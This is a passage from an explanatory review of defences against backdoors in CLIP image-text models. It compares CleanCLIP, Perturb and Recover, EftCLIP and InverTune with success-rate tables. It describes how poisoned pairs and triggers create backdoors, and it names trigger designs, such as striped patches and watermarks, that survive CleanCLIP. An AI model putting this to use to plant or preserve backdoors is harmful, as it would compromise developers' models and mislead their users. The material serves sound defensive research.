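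The clean-label result is puzzling. Swapping captions shouldn't help there, because the caption closest to a patched picture of a banana is still about bananas. *CleanCLIP* tested training on poisoned data with an extra loss that compares images with altered images, and captions with altered captions. This cut the success rate of a clean-label attack from 83.6% to 0.01%, but left three other attacks above 88%. SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP also train within each modality, which may be why they stop the clean-label attack.

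Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimises the patch to reduce the distance OTCCLIP measures between triggered images and the false captions. The attack never succeeded, but they don't report whether the same patch works on an undefended model.

These defences need no trusted clean data, but the developer has to control the whole training run. At the speeds in the table, 32 epochs would take about 44 hours with RoCLIP, 68 with OTCCLIP and 134 with SafeCLIP.

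### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

Fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss hardly removes the backdoor. No clean pair contains the trigger, so training does little to change how the model responds to it.

CleanCLIP adds a loss within each modality:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1. The added loss has the same form as CLIP's, but each image has to pick out an altered copy of itself instead of its caption, and each caption does the same among altered captions. This encourages the image encoder to rely on what is in the picture, regardless of any text. The tests used models trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisons, then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs. The four middle columns give the attack success rate:

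| Fine-tuning loss | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Clean-label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18.3–19.3% |
| CLIP's loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1–19.0% |

The within-modality loss removes the backdoor, and CLIP's own loss keeps the images and captions aligned. Ten passes over 100,000 pairs is about half a percent as much training as the original 64 passes over three million pairs.

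CleanCLIP also worked well against small numbers of poisons. A patch backdoor with 75 poisons in CC3M succeeded 95% of the time, a much stronger result than Carlini and Terzis got with that number. After fine-tuning with a heavier within-modality loss, the success rate was 2.4% for 75 poisons, 3.7% for 300 and 7.7% for 1,500. The effect of a small set of poisons on the model seems easier to remove, even though the poisons themselves are harder to find in the data.

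However, the method needs a lot of clean data to remove backdoors triggered by patches. The BadNet patch still worked 53% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs and 50% after 50,000. The source of the pairs matters too. With 100,000 pairs from MS COCO instead of CC3M, the patch still worked 29% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped to about 15%.

Developers who only want to recognise a fixed set of classes can take the simpler route of fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled photos. Doing this with 50 photos for each ImageNet class cut the success rate of all four attacks to 0.17% or less.

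### Triggers that survive CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP's altered copies contain noise, shifted colours and other distortions, and the usual test triggers are random noise. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) suspected that CleanCLIP works because its distortions resemble these triggers. They replaced the noise triggers with coloured stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". After CleanCLIP, the striped patch still succeeded 62.3% of the time and the watermark 42.4%, compared with 14.2% for the ordinary patch and 19.5% for blended noise. Giving the within-modality loss more weight didn't help against the stripes. Adding stripes to the distortions helped against a blended striped trigger, but the watermark still worked, and a defender doesn't know which pattern to add. The caption attacks in *ToxicTextCLIP* reportedly get past CleanCLIP too.

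Singh and colleagues' own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), doesn't depend on distortions that resemble the trigger. It pushes the model away from its poisoned state while training it on clean pairs. For a batch of $B$ images, the distance from the poisoned model is

$$S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert u_i-u_i^{\text{old}}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos(u_i,u_i^{\text{old}})$$

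where $u_i$ is the new embedding of image $i$ and $u_i^{\text{old}}$ its embedding in the poisoned model. Captions have a distance of the same form. PAR subtracts half of each distance from CLIP's loss, so lowering the loss means moving away. Once a distance passes a chosen threshold, its term drops out. When both have dropped out, only CLIP's loss remains, and the model recovers its accuracy.

This reasoning has a gap, because rotating all the image and caption embeddings together would move every embedding but leave their similarities, and therefore the backdoor, unchanged. The results suggest that training doesn't usually do this. With 250,000 clean pairs, PAR reduced the backdoor's success rate to 6.3% for the ordinary patch, 0.0% for blended noise and 18.1% for the watermark. Clean accuracy fell from about 57% to 53%, about as much as with CleanCLIP. PAR also worked with generated images,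 which helps a defender without trusted pairs.

Singh and colleagues also applied RoCLIP to these models for comparison, and the ordinary patch still worked 75.1% of the time. This is little evidence of how well RoCLIP works in its intended use, because the models already had the backdoor when they applied it.

### Using image segmentation to find the trigger

EftCLIP, a method by Hossain and colleagues, uses a second model to check whether the objects a poisoned CLIP model recognises are in the image. The CLIP model lists the objects, and FastSAM, a model that divides images into regions, tries to locate each one. If the list for a photo of a river includes a boat, water and an umbrella, but FastSAM finds only the boat and the water, "umbrella" becomes a suspected target of the attack. EftCLIP uses these suspected labels to choose the clean pairs for fine-tuning, which otherwise follows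 CleanCLIP's procedure.

EftCLIP detected the trigger in 87% to 90% of patched images, but every image in that test had the patch, and Hossain and colleagues give no false-alarm rate on clean images. A defender would also need some triggered images to begin with. The printed algorithm clears a suspected object if the poisoned model names it again in one of the cropped regions, so a crop that includes the patch could wrongly clear "umbrella".

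After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, the success rates of four attacks fell from between 94% and 100% to between 8.4% and 12.3%, and accuracy hardly changed. The BadNet patch still succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% after CleanCLIP. This gain is small, and although the method is meant to need less clean data, it used as many pairs as CleanCLIP. The gap was larger for a model pretrained on 400 million pairs, 13.9% against 17.0%, again with equal amounts of clean data. However, the figures for CleanCLIP and for the poisoned model match those in the CleanCLIP paper, where the target was a banana, not an umbrella. They were probably copied from that paper, so the two methods may not have started from the same poisoned model.

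### Reconstructing the trigger first

InverTune, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented in February 2026, tries to recover both the attacker's target and a working trigger before it changes the model.

To find the target, it searches for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify almost any image. In a clean model, the resulting errors settle on different classes from one search to the next. In a backdoored model, they tend to fall on the attacker's target, because the backdoor has made that the easiest mistake to cause. InverTune picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

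$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

For the BadCLIP attack with "mushroom" as its target, that share rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The gap was much smaller for WaNet, where the same two classes rose by 26.4 and 26.0 points.

InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that target, much as the Neural Cleanse search did for CC3M's birthday cakes, but it also keeps the triggered images close to the originals. The reconstructed trigger must have the same effect as the attacker's, but it can look different. InverTune finds the neurons that react most strongly to it and adjusts only those until they respond similarly to triggered and clean images. A second term in the loss keeps the model's similarity scores for clean images close to their old values.

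Reconstructing the trigger is essential to the repair. When Sun and colleagues used the adversarial pattern instead, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 54% of the time afterward, compared with 0.5% when they used the reconstructed trigger.

The whole procedure took about two hours on one consumer GPU and used 50,000 ImageNet photos. Sun and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR and CleanerCLIP, a successor to CleanCLIP. The baselines got 500,000 clean pairs from CC3M. The models were versions of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50, which Sun and colleagues had backdoored by fine-tuning. All but the last row give attack success rates on ImageNet:

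| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.7% | 33.7% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 64.1% | 52.4% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Periodic pattern (SIG) | 82.6% | 55.6% | 36.7% | 9.9% | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 96.2% | 58.4% | 25.0% | 10.9% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 19.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
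| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 86.0% | 75.2% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| Average clean accuracy | 57.6% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 53.1% | 55.0% |

InverTune did best on every attack except BadEncoder, which alters the image encoder directly instead of poisoning pairs. InverTune's lead was widest on BadCLIP. With a ViT-B/32 image encoder, BadCLIP succeeded 79% of the time after CleanCLIP, 76% after PAR, 65% after CleanerCLIP and 0.2% after InverTune.

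These results warrant some caution because they come from InverTune's own paper, which changed PAR's learning rates after the original settings failed to reproduce PAR's published results. InverTune also repaired the model with ImageNet photos and chose its target from the ImageNet classes, which suits a test on ImageNet. It did equally well at retrieving captions on MS COCO, but the target was still "mushroom", an ImageNet class.

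Results for older methods also vary widely between studies. After cleaning with CleanCLIP, the blended attack still succeeded 9.8% of the time in CleanCLIP's own paper, 19.5% in tests by Singh and colleagues, and 52.4% here. The amount of clean data can't explain this, since the study with the worst result used the most. The models did differ. CleanCLIP's were trained from scratch on poisoned data, while the other two teams added the backdoor to a model that was already trained. A published success rate therefore may not carry over to another model.

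InverTune depends heavily on finding the right target. When Sun and colleagues gave it "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the repair still worked, but when they gave it the unrelated label "bee", BadCLIP still succeeded 79% of the time. They expect the 1,000 ImageNet classes to include a close relative of almost any target, which seems optimistic for an attack aimed at a particular person or brand.

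InverTune also failed to identify the target at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or about 50 of 500,000 pairs. This did little harm, because the attack worked only 1.3% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the attack succeeded 66% of the time, and InverTune reduced that success rate to 0.05%. In a dataset of several million pairs, a 0.01% poisoning rate means hundreds of poisoned pairs, which might be enough to create a working backdoor. That case remains untested.

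When one model had four backdoors, a single repair left three of them working more than 20% of the time. A second repair brought the success rate of all four below 2.5%.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses a similar approach for prompt-tuned CLIP models, which are adapted to a task by learning part of the prompt. It reconstructs a perturbation for every class, selects the most anomalous one, and fine-tunes the model on perturbed images with their correct labels. This requires a small labelled dataset and lowers the attack success rate to below 10%.

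### The poisoned pairs remain

Repairing a backdoored model can make it safe to use, but the poisoned pairs remain in the training data. Anyone who trains another model on that data will probably get the backdoor again and have to repair that model too. RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP also leave the data poisoned and protect only the training runs that use them.

Repairs are also hard to check. A developer who applies CleanCLIP or PAR without knowing the trigger can confirm that the model is still accurate, but not that the backdoor is gone. The supposedly clean pairs used for the repair may themselves include poisons. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from a version of CC3M with 300 poisons would contain about ten of them. Using generated images or a curated collection such as ImageNet would avoid this.

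Some of these methods could help find the poisons, although none of the teams tried this. InverTune identifies the target, such as mushrooms, so an investigator could search for captions that mention it. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the 1,500 poisons shared only 131 captions. Each caption therefore appeared about eleven times, and counting duplicates would reveal them. An investigator can also use the reconstructed trigger as the query for an attribution method.

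Running EftCLIP's comparison on the training images could list those in which CLIP recognises the target but the segmentation model doesn't. FastSAM takes about 40 milliseconds per image, so three million images would take about 33 hours, plus the time for CLIP. This check would miss clean-label poisons too.

An investigator should save a copy of the poisoned model before repairing it. Attribution requires a model that still misclassifies the triggered image, and a successful repair removes that behaviour.
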